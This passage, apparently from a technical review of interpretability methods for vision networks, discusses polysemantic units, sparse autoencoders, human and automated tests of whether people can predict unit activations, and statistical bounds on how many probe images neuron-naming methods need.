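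The calculated shares are close to the measured ones for all layers, except in the bottom row. This gives only rough support to weighting activations by their size, as in the curve study, because the measured shares are averages over many channels and other distributions could fit equally well. The absolute values also count harmful and helpful effects equally, and an image that the network barely gets right can show a large effect regardless of what the channel detects.

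The ablations also don't show that the strongest images are misleading. A name based on the top 15 images is incomplete only if the images that activate the unit less contain something different, rather than weaker versions of the same feature.

### A second feature further down the ranking

For some polysemantic units, the strongest images differ in content from those that activate the unit less strongly. In the last group of layers in ResNet-50, the strongest images for unit 136 show snow and skiing, while many of the weaker ones show dogs and similar animals. Oikarinen and Weng found this by dividing the range from zero to the unit's highest activation into eight equal intervals and plotting which ImageNet categories appeared in each. They also found that unit 140 responded to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different levels.

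As in the earlier example of dog faces and dot arrays, a stronger feature can crowd a weaker one out of the top ranks, but sampling lower activations can reveal the weaker one. Suppose snow and dogs each activate a unit on 500 images, with exponentially distributed activations that average 100 for snow and 50 for dogs. The expected number of images above a level t is then

snow: 500 · e^(−t/100)  dogs: 500 · e^(−t/50)

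Dogs account for half the images that activate the unit and a third of its total activation. But at t = 320, only about 20 snow images and one dog remain, so someone who looks at the top 21 would probably name the unit "snow" and treat the dog as an accident.

Between 50 and 100, there would be about 119 snow images and 116 dog images. Five random images from this range would have a 97% chance of including at least one dog. Adding them to the list would be a more effective check than extending it from 20 to 25 images.

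The choice of levels matters for a mostly inactive unit. If the unit is active on 5% of images, dividing all images into ten equal groups by rank puts every active image in the top group. It is better to divide only the active images, or to divide the range of activations into equal intervals. Equal intervals give the rare strong images as many places in the sample as the common weak ones, so estimating how often a feature activates the unit requires weighting each interval by the number of images in it.

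A unit that responds more weakly to a different object may not be polysemantic. A flat arc weakly activates unit 379 because it resembles the preferred curve. Images of dogs could likewise activate unit 136 because they share something with snow scenes, such as a texture or a typical background. Testing images of dogs without that background, or checking which parts of the previous layer contribute to the activation, would help to show whether the unit is polysemantic or responds to a shared feature.

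Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit by a weighted list of up to ten concepts instead of one name. For two concepts, the predicted activation for an image x is

s(x) = w₁ · P(snow | x) + w₂ · P(dog | x)

where each P is the probability that the image contains the concept, and the weights are chosen to fit the unit's activations on all images. When a separate image-text model estimated these probabilities for new images, the predictions for units in ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations. The figure was 0.19 for names from CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.09 for MILAN. Longer descriptions clearly help, but a correlation of 0.38 explains only about 14% of the variation.

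### Sparse autoencoders

If a feature corresponds to a combination of units, researchers can look for that combination instead of lengthening each unit's description. Suppose dogs activate units 1 and 2 together, and cars activate units 1 and 3. Unit 1 is polysemantic, but the pair of active units distinguishes dogs from cars.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find such combinations. If x is the list of activations at one position in a layer, it computes

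z_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = c + Σ_i z_i d_i

Each z_i is the strength of one learned feature, and d_i is the pattern of unit activations that the feature stands for. Training adjusts all the weights, patterns and constants to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

Like the sparse coding model of 1996, this has a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, but it computes the feature strengths in one pass through a small network instead of running a separate optimization for each input. The dictionary usually contains more features than the layer has units, so that features sharing a unit can each get their own entry.

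Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of that network. The individual units that detect curves in layer 3b cover most orientations but leave gaps. Gorton found autoencoder features that respond to curves in several of these gaps, and confirmed their preferences with drawn curves of different orientations and sizes. Someone who studied only individual units could have concluded that the network had no detector for those orientations.

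Gorton also examined a unit in the same layer that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. With a higher sparsity penalty, the shared feature became weaker and the other two became stronger. This suggests that the shared feature was partly a failure of the autoencoder. It also shows that the features an autoencoder finds depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

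Other units split in a similar way. For example, one that responds to boundaries with fur on one side became two features, a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. To check that features were consistent, Gorton sampled images from ten equal intervals of activation rather than only the strongest. These early examples are promising, but the study didn't measure how often autoencoder features are clearer than units.

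In September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested autoencoder features more systematically. They trained three kinds of autoencoder on three vision networks and three image collections, which gives 27 combinations. They then scored the features automatically:

1. Find the ten images that activate a feature most strongly. Divide each into a 4×4 grid and have a model write a caption for every square.
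2. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of the images, and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Give the model this explanation with the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in every square.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The autoencoders' reconstructions explained 89–99% of the variation in the networks' activations, but the average correlation scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. Common proxies for interpretability, such as how different the learned patterns are from one another, did not reliably predict these scores. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that people can understand the features.

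The study provides less clear evidence about sparse features, because many of the features it tested were not sparse. About half of the features were active at any given position with the standard type of autoencoder, about 20% with a second type, and 0.8% with the third, called MP.

The MP features had average scores of 0.28 to 0.43. On ImageNet pictures, they scored higher than both other types for the networks DINOv2 and ViT, but the standard type scored highest for SigLIP. Very sparse features can evidently score at least as well as dense ones.

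A clear feature can also score low if the captions leave out what matters or the language model explains or predicts badly. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the score fell to about zero, so the captions carry relevant information. Their check against human judgement gave a correlation of 0.62, but it covered only two features and 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

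The scores compare autoencoders with one another, so they don't show whether the features are easier to explain than ordinary units. Each test image is either one of a feature's ten strongest or chosen at random, so a feature that also responds moderately to a second kind of image could still get a high score.

### Selectivity in larger networks

Whether the strongest images represent a unit may also depend on the size of the network. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (June 2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues studied language and vision models of increasing size. They focused on "Rosetta neurons", units that have a close counterpart in an independently trained network. To find them, they ran the same images through two networks and correlated the activations of every unit in one with those of every unit in the other. Two units match if each is the other's most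 strongly correlated unit.

The vision models had between 80 million and 5 billion parameters. The number of matched units grew roughly as N^α, where N is the total number of units and α was between 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many units would have about four times as many matched units, so the matched share would fall by 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and did not show this trend.

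Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for units of their own. Let feature r have importance w_r, proportional to r^(−β) with β above 1, and let s_r measure how cleanly a single unit represents it. The network maximizes

Σ_r w_r · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ_r s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a feature cleaner helps less and less. At the best allocation, every feature that gets any of the budget has the same value of w_r/(1 + s_r), which gives

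s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest. The cut-off grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of units. In a larger network, the features that already had clean units become cleaner still, but a growing share of units carries mixtures. An exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to a β of about 1.4 to 2.

To test this prediction in vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 strongest images for each unit, with maps of where the unit was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all the responses. They tested five groups of 100 matched units and five groups of 100 unmatched units at each size of OpenCLIP. As the network grew, the share judged to have a single feature rose among matched units and fell among unmatched ones. Unmatched units are a growing majority, so a unit picked at random from a large network may be harder to name from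 its strongest images than one from a small network.

Dravid and colleagues also varied the number of images shown to the judge, from 2 to 50. With more images, the judge classified fewer units in both groups as having a single feature, though the shares began to level off at around 20 images. The difference between the groups stayed about the same, so it is more reliable than any absolute share of single-feature units.

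Some of the decline could come from requiring one feature to explain every image. If each image independently had a 99% chance of fitting, all of them would fit for 98% of units with two images, 82% with 20 and 61% with 50. But extra images can also reveal a real second feature, and the check can't distinguish between these two causes. Even 50 images are only the top 0.1% of the 50,000 in the collection, so the check would miss a feature that appears only further down the ranking.

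## Tests of whether people can predict a unit from its images, 2020 to 2026

Someone who understands a unit from the images that activate it most strongly should be able to predict how it responds to images they haven't seen. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into an experiment that several later studies reused.

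In each trial, a participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it weakly. Between the two sets are two new photographs, one from each extreme of activation. The participant picks the one they think activates the channel more strongly, says how confident they are, and then learns whether the choice was right. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

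To find the extremes, Borowski and colleagues ranked ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs by the channel's pre-ReLU activation, averaged over its map. The lowest-ranked photographs therefore push this average furthest below zero, rather than just leaving the unit off. For the curve detector described earlier, they might show curves of the wrong orientation.

### Photographs and synthesized images

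Ten people took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. Their accuracy was 92 ± 2% with photographs as reference images and 82 ± 4% with images synthesized by gradient ascent (the ± figures are two standard errors). Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance.

A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73 ± 4% for photographs and 64 ± 5% for synthesized images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 91 ± 3% for photographs and 72 ± 4% for synthesized images. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than the others.

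Photographs may have an advantage here that has little to do with the feature the unit responds to. If most of a unit's strongest photographs show a bird on a branch, the test photograph probably does too, and a participant can match the birds even if the unit responds only to branches. A synthesized image that isolates the branch gives the participant no bird to match. A correct choice based on photographs therefore doesn't show that the participant knows which part of the picture matters. Borowski and colleagues reply, reasonably, that they aim to explain how units behave on natural images, which is what the task tests.

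### Covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that knowledge more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch 90 pixels wide covering about 16% of the picture. They placed the patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

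Five groups of 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw different reference images, all from the strongly activating extreme:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthesized | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, photographs mixed with synthesized images, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

Synthesized images helped a little but were no better overall than photographs, even though they are supposed to isolate the cause of a response. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1–6 percentage points higher than the paid participants, so carelessness can't explain the low scores.

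People can do better than chance without any reference images because some parts of a picture are more likely to matter. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area. People who saw the reference images were only about four percentage points more accurate than these rules.

The two copies show the same scene, so matching the general subject of the picture doesn't help. This may be one reason accuracy was so much lower than the 92% in the earlier task. Another may be that the two activations were often closer together, since Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the difference between them. As in earlier masking tests, a feature that appears twice in a picture can still be visible when the patch covers one instance of it.

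### Nine networks

Both studies used InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), a network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* whether units in newer and larger networks are easier to predict. Size might help because a larger network can spread its features across more units.

More than 1,900 people did the original two-choice task on 767 units from nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some networks were trained on about a million ImageNet pictures, and others on 400 million captioned pictures. The participants gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

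With photographs as reference images, people were about 80% accurate for every network. No network's units were easier to predict than GoogLeNet's, and those of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, were slightly harder. Synthesized images helped less than photographs for all seven networks where the researchers tried them.

Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so it can't rule out a small benefit of scale. The largest network was also small by current standards. But the result doesn't support the hope that units become much easier to understand as networks grow.

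An appendix examines whether sparsely active units are easier to predict, as they might be if each responds to one particular thing. It reports no meaningful relation between accuracy and either of two measures of sparseness: the share of positions where the pre-activation is zero or negative, averaged over ImageNet's validation images, and the share of those images for which the pre-activation is zero or negative across the whole map.

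With about 84 units per network, a correlation below roughly 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from zero, so a weak relation could exist. A strong relation is also unlikely because of how the task is designed. Both test images come from the far ends of the ranking, so whether the unit is active for the images in between hardly matters.

### Why the extremes are easy

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the networks with the same reference images but less extreme test images. They took the strongly activating test image from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where the image still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the collection does. With synthesized reference images, it fell almost to chance. The units that were easiest to predict with the most extreme test images weren't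 reliably the easiest with the less extreme ones.

A simple model shows how a vague idea of a unit can be enough at the extremes. Suppose the activations follow a bell curve, and a participant's estimates have a correlation of only 0.3 with the real values, which explains 9% of the variation. The participant picks the test image with the higher estimate:

| The two test images | Correct choices |
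|---|---|
| Three standard deviations above and below the average | 91% |
| 99th and 1st percentiles | 85% |
| 95th and 5th percentiles | 77% |
| 85th and 15th percentiles | 68% |
| Two random images | 60% |

This participant would do about as well as the people in the 2020 experiment, but would do little better than chance when choosing between two ordinary photographs. The two-choice task measures the ability to tell the images that activate a unit most from those that activate it least. Real activations and estimates needn't follow bell curves, so the exact percentages don't carry over to real experiments.

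The harder versions may be unfair if moderately activating images show a different feature from the reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues answer that the activations they plotted have a single peak and taper off smoothly, so the images probably reflect the same kind of behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the activations of the unit in the earlier example, which responds strongly to snow and less strongly to dogs, would also taper off smoothly. The drop in accuracy could therefore come partly from second features that the reference images don't show. In either case, the reference images are a poor guide to the unit's more ordinary responses.

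Asking people which of two ordinary images activates a unit more also makes less sense when the unit is mostly inactive. If a ReLU unit is active on 5% of images, it outputs zero for both images in 90% of random pairs, so those pairs have no right answer. Asking whether an image activates the unit at all would be more useful.

A person can score high in the two-choice task and still be poor at picking out the images that activate a unit from an ordinary collection. Suppose a person recognizes 90% of the images that activate a unit, but wrongly picks out 10% of those that don't. Given one image of each kind, and guessing when unsure, the person chooses correctly 90% of the time. But if the unit is active on 1% of the images in an ordinary collection, only about 8% of the images the person picks out activate it.

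### An automated score

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that compares images.

The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of two images as people do. Let E₊ and E₋ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test image q and the images in E. The program first computes how much better q fits the strongly activating group:

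Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋)

If q₊ is the test image that really activates the unit more and q₋ is the other one, the probability of a correct choice is

P = σ(α · [Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The constant α controls how confident the program is. The unit's score is the average of P over 20 trials with different images.

Suppose q₊ has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the weakly activating ones, so its Δ is 0.2. If the values for q₋ are 0.3 and 0.4, its Δ is −0.1, and the difference is 0.3. With α = 6.25, P is 87%. (The researchers report α = 0.16, but multiplying by 0.16 could never give a score above about 0.65, and they report scores of 0.99. Presumably the program divides by 0.16, which is the same as multiplying by 6.25.)

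The scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 across the units from the 2023 study. The researchers estimate that the highest possible correlation is 0.82, because each unit's human score comes from only about 30 answers. The correlation was 0.98 when both measures were averaged over each network.

They also used the program to choose new units from GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring in each network, and tested 236 people on them. People did better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and worse on the low-scoring ones. This is stronger evidence than the match with old data, since the program made its predictions before people were tested on these units.

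Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classify ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Networks differed mostly in their lowest-scoring units, some of which scored close to chance.

Units in wider layers tended to score higher, which fits the idea that units in narrow layers have to share features. A ResNet-50's scores rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours and later replaces them with more complex ones.

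People could predict the extreme responses of the ResNet-50's units better than chance even before training, when its weights were random and the units hadn't learned to detect anything. This seemed to be because the units depended heavily on colour.

The 2024 study also counts constant units, defined as those whose highest and lowest activations on ImageNet's training set differ by less than 10⁻⁸. Of the 835 networks, 256 had no constant units. More than 1% of units were constant in 89 networks, and more than 5% in 22. This suggests that unresponsive units are uncommon in most networks. However, many of the activations were measured before the activation function, where a unit that ReLU always sets to zero can still vary. Such a unit wouldn't count as constant, so the figures may understate the number of dead units.

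An automated score has the same limits as the task it imitates. A unit with two clear features can also get the same score as a unit with one vague feature. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate automatic measures for how clear the common theme of a set of images is and whether the set has several meanings.

### Choosing correctly by elimination

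DreamSim measures how similar two images look overall. It uses no information about the unit, yet it predicts human accuracy almost as well as the noise in the data allows. People may therefore be matching images by subject without working out what the unit detects.

In May 2026, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested one version of this objection in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. In one example, the weakly activating images show corn, so the unit is clearly not a corn detector, but the strongly activating images have no theme that is easy to name. A participant can still choose the correct test image by rejecting the one that belongs with the corn. Colin and colleagues call this semantic grouping.

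A control experiment used the same weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, around rank 25,000 of 50,000. These images give little information about what activates the unit, so participants who relied on understanding its feature should have scored 50%. Their accuracy was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1–62.0%) and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32 (51.3–55.9%).

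In 2023, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which puts the ViT ahead, at about 26 points above its baseline compared with 23 for the ResNet.

The reversal depends on this way of correcting the scores. Suppose instead that a participant either solves a trial or guesses. An accuracy of 83% then means solving 66% of trials, and a baseline of 60% means solving 20% by elimination. If the chance of recognizing the feature doesn't depend on whether elimination works, participants recognized it in about 57.5% of trials for the ResNet. The same calculation gives 56.9% for the ViT, which makes the two networks practically equal. The control shows convincingly that small differences between networks in this task mean little, but it doesn't show which of these two is easier to understand.

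Using the weakly activating images to rule out a test image accounts for only 10 of the 33 points above chance for the ResNet, and about 4 of 30 for the ViT. But the control doesn't test whether people match a test image to the strongly activating images without knowing what the unit responds to. Someone who sees nine dogs and picks the test image with a dog may not know whether the unit responds to ears, fur or grass.

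Weakly activating images can also contain information about a unit. In the human test on modelled V4 neurons, people did best when they saw both the most and the least activating images. People who use the weakly activating images may therefore understand the unit, though these images can also let them answer without understanding what activates it.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two tasks in which participants could not answer by eliminating a wrong image. They also tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, excluding features active on more than 10% of image patches. For each feature, participants saw a synthesized image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where in these photographs the feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph,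 or wrote a short description of the feature.

The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

0.5 · p/m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

A click on a pixel of average value therefore scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest pixel scores close to 1. Random clicks don't always average 0.5, although Colin and colleagues describe that score as chance. If a feature is active in one small spot, so that 80% of pixels are below average, random clicks average only 0.35.

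Descriptions received two scores. The first is their similarity to the strongly activating regions, as judged by CLIP. Unrelated descriptions average 0.19 on this score. The second is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the six vision transformers had learned from labelled categories. The other four are foundation models, which learn from large general collections, either without labels (the DINO models) or from captions (CLIP and SigLIP), and serve as a basis for many tasks. The click scores below are percentages:

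| Model | Clicks | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, labelled | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S, labelled | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement, so confidence is evidently a poor sign that someone has understood a feature.

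Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to show this. With six models, a correlation is statistically significant only if its magnitude exceeds about 0.8. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were −0.48 for clicks, and −0.60 and −0.48 for the two description scores. These are close to the −0.5 that the automated score gave across 835 networks, so a moderate negative relation remains quite possible.

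How concentrated a feature's activity is within an image best predicted the click scores, with a correlation of 0.91. The scoring can't explain this, since random clicks score lower on concentrated features. The 2023 study tested a similar idea, that units with a clear local peak are easier to predict, and found no strong relation. It compared units within each network instead of whole-model averages, and it used the two-choice task, where participants didn't need to know where in the image a unit was active.

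For the new photographs in the clicking task, Colin and colleagues drew one ImageNet picture from each of 559 broad categories instead of choosing from the extremes of a ranking. They tested the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction for each picture. This is closer to ordinary use than the two-choice task. But participants know the feature is present and only have to find it, so the task doesn't show whether they could tell the few images that activate a rarely active feature from the many that don't.

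## How many probe images are needed, with the bounds of 2025

A few hundred images may be enough to see a unit respond, but choosing the right name for it from 1,000 candidates can take more than two million images. The number depends on how rarely the unit is active, and even more on what the researcher wants to know.

### Seeing a unit respond

Suppose a unit is active on a fraction p of images and a researcher draws n images at random. Each image leaves the unit inactive with probability 1 − p, so the probability that at least one image activates it is

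1 − (1 − p)^n

For 95% confidence, (1 − p)^n must be at most 0.05. This takes 29 images at p = 0.1, 299 at p = 0.01 and 2,995 at p = 0.001. For small p, the number needed is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The least active unit that Li and colleagues found in T5, which fired on about 0.001% of inputs, would take about 300,000 images.

By the same calculation, if none of n images activates the unit, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, that limit is 0.006%. The unit could be dead, or it could still be active on as many as 77 of the 1.28 million training images.

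A whole layer needs more images than a single unit. If 1,000 units are each active on 1% of images, about 50 of them will stay inactive across 299 images. For a 95% chance that every unit is active at least once, the expected number of units that are never active, 1,000 × 0.99^n, should be at most 0.05, which takes 986 images.

These formulas assume that the images are independent draws from one source. Frames from the same video mostly show the same things, so a thousand frames from ten videos may be little more useful than ten independent images. Several crops from one photograph cause the same problem. With p = 0.01, the chance that at least one of ten independent images activates the unit is about 10%, while with a thousand it is almost certain.

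### Collecting examples

One active image is little evidence of what a unit detects, so a researcher might want at least 20. If the unit is active on a fraction p of images, a random sample of 20/p images contains 20 active ones on average, but almost half of such samples contain fewer. For small p, the number of active images in a sample of n approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean np. This mean has to be about 28 for a 95% chance of at least 20 active images, so the researcher needs about 28/p images, which is 2,800 at p = 0.01 and 28,000 at p = 0.001. For a 95% chance of at least 100 active images, the researcher needs about 117/p.

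If the unit responds to several features, p should be the frequency of the rarest one that matters. Collecting examples of a feature that accounts for a tenth of the unit's active images takes ten times as many probe images as collecting the same number of active images of any kind.

None of these counts guarantees that the sample includes an image that triggers the unit's strongest response. Suppose a unit responds weakly to one image in 100 and strongly to one in 100,000. A sample of 2,800 images will probably contain 20 that trigger the weak response, but it has only a 3% chance of containing one that triggers the strong response.

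With 3/q random images, a researcher can be 95% sure of having at least one from the top fraction q of all images, ranked by response. For the 50,000 validation images, q is again 0.006%. But q doesn't measure how much stronger the responses get within that top fraction. The highest response may keep rising with every tenfold increase in images, as it did for the goldfish unit.

### Picking a name from a list

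Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how many images a naming method needs before its choice can be trusted. They describe a unit as a function f(x) that gives one activation for each image x, and a concept as a function c(x) that gives the probability that the image shows the concept. A naming method uses the probe images to estimate the similarity, sim(f, c), between the unit and each concept in a list C of candidates, then picks the concept with the highest estimate, ĉ.

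Yan and colleagues compare naming a unit to machine learning in reverse. Training is a search for a network that fits a concept chosen by people, while naming is a search for a concept that fits a unit in an existing network. In both cases, the best score on a sample tends to overstate how well the chosen network or concept fits.

Suppose a unit is active on 20 probe images, and the method chooses its name from a list of 1,000, each of which truly fits only 2% of the images that activate the unit. None of these names describes the unit well. But if chance matches are independent, about seven names will fit at least three of the 20 images, so the method will report a name that appears to fit 15% or more.

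To allow for this, Yan and colleagues start with the error for one concept. If a score is the share of m independent images that meet some condition, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most

r = √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. For a list of |C| concepts, the probability that at least one score is off by more than r is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. This is the union bound. Allowing each concept a probability of only δ/|C| keeps the sum below δ, and the formula becomes

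r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / (2m))

With 1,000 concepts, δ = 0.05 and an error of 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000) ≈ 10.6, and m is 10.6/0.005, or about 2,120. For the 20,000 words that CLIP-Dissect can use, m rises only to about 2,720. Halving the error, however, takes four times as many images.

The bound on the chosen name is twice as wide as the bound on a single score, because the chosen name's score may be overestimated by up to r while the best name's score is underestimated by up to r. With m = 2,120, the true score of the chosen name can therefore be up to 0.1 below that of the best name on the list. Reducing this gap to 0.05 takes about 8,480 images.

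### Which images count towards m

The effective sample size, m, counts only the probe images that affect the similarity score. For most similarity measures, it is much smaller than the total number of probe images. For example, recall is the share of a concept's images that activate the unit, so m counts only the images that show the concept.

The main table in Yan and colleagues' paper defines the relevant quantities as fractions of the probe set, but their appendix on recall uses counts. The formula only makes sense with counts. If 2,500 of 50,000 images are active, using 0.05 instead of 2,500 would give an error of about 10 for a score between 0 and 1.

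The next table gives the number of probe images needed for an error of 0.05 with 1,000 concepts, when the unit is active on 5% of images and the concept appears in 0.1%.

| Measure | Images that count | Probe images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (unit and concept agree) | All | 2,120 |
| Precision (active images with the concept) | Images that activate the unit | 42,400 |
| IoU | Images with activity, the concept or both | 42,300 |
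| Recall | Images with the concept | 2.1 million |
| AUROC | ρ(1 − ρ) times the probe set, where ρ is the concept's frequency | 2.1 million |

AUROC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random image without it. The IoU figure is for a unit that responds to 90% of the concept's images. For recall and AUROC, the rarest concept on the list determines how many probes are needed, because the bound has to hold for every concept. For precision, the number depends on how often the unit is active, and a unit active on 0.1% of images would also need 2.1 million probes.

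Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true score, so it often gives a larger sample size than necessary. For a single concept it gives 738 images, while the usual normal approximation gives 385 if the true score is 0.5 and about 140 if it is 0.9. The Hoeffding bound is therefore good for planning, but a smaller sample may still be useful.

The bound can also be too weak to be useful. Yan and colleagues assume that the images are independent and come from the distribution of interest. Network Dissection computes IoU over millions of pixels, but neighbouring pixels aren't independent, so m is probably closer to the number of images than to the number of pixels. An error of 0.05 is larger than Network Dissection's IoU cut-off of 0.04, and reducing the error to 0.01 would require an m of about 53,000.

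### Why accuracy is a poor choice

Accuracy needs the fewest images by far, but for a mostly inactive unit it measures almost nothing of interest. If the unit and the concept have nothing to do with each other, they still agree whenever the unit is off and the concept is absent. At the rates in the table, the expected agreement is

0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.949

Now suppose the unit responds to 90% of the images that show the concept. Its recall is far above the 5% expected by chance, but its accuracy is 0.951, only 0.0017 above chance. That difference is one thirtieth of the error that the bound allows with 2,120 images. To separate the two accuracies with the same bound, r must be half the difference. This requires about 7.3 million images, more than three times the number needed to estimate recall with an error of 0.05.

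*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found a related fault in many common measures, whose scores hardly change even after massive changes to the concept labels. A measure can converge quickly because it doesn't depend much on the concept.

### The simulations

Yan and colleagues checked their bounds on artificial data with known true scores. They marked the unit's top 5% of activations as active, drew 1,000 samples of each size, and recorded the error that 95% of the samples stayed below.

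In the first case, the concept appears in 5% of images and the unit responds to 60% of them. Accuracy converged fastest, then AUROC, then precision, recall and IoU at similar rates. In the second case, as in the table, the concept appears in 0.1% of images and recall is 90%. Accuracy still converged fastest, but recall and AUROC converged much more slowly than precision and IoU, as the formulas predict.

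Yan and colleagues suggest that for rare concepts, switching from AUROC to another measure can reduce the error. That is true of the absolute error, but precision and IoU in this second case are only about 0.018, because most of the unit's activity has nothing to do with the concept. With 10,000 images, the standard deviation of the precision estimate is about 0.006, a third of the true value. The standard deviation for recall is about 0.095, but that is only 11% of the true value of 0.9, so recall is more informative about this concept despite its larger absolute error.

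Another simulation tested the choice of a concept from 1,000 candidates with frequencies between 0.01% and 10%. The gap between the chosen concept and the best one shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of probe images. Measures that use the full range of activations, such as correlation, showed about the same rate on artificial data.

For output units of a ResNet-50 and their own ImageNet categories, AUROC did significantly better on real data than on the artificial data as the number of samples grew. Yan and colleagues think this is because output units separate their categories very well. A score close to 1 varies less from sample to sample, and the worst-case formula does not include this effect.

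The fixed 5% cutoff fails for very sparse units, as does Network Dissection's fixed 0.5%. If a ReLU unit is active on 0.1% of images, 49 of every 50 images that the 5% cutoff marks as active have an activation of zero.

### Names that change

Using more probe images changes the names given to units. Yan and colleagues applied CLIP-Dissect to units in the last group of layers of a ResNet-50, using 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 of ImageNet's validation images. Across the four sizes, one unit got the names "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another got "sculpture", "reptiles" and "python". They say the names became more accurate with more images. This is plausible, since 100 random images have only about a 10% chance of including one from any given category of ImageNet's 1,000. But they show only a few examples and didn't measure the improvement.

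Most researchers can't collect a new probe set just to see whether a name survives. Yan and colleagues therefore resample the one they have, a method called bootstrapping:

1. Draw images from the probe set at random, putting each one back, until the new set is as large as the old one. On average it contains about 63% of the original images, some of them more than once.
2. Run the naming method on the new set and note the name.
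3. Repeat this K times and count how often each name comes up.

The experiments used K = 100. Resampling added only about 30% to the running time for CLIP-Dissect with about 1,200 concepts, because the network has to process each image only once. With 20,000 words, resampling took longer than computing the activations.

The results for three networks vary a great deal:

| Method | Network | Share of runs with the most frequent name | Names needed to cover 90% of runs |
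|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
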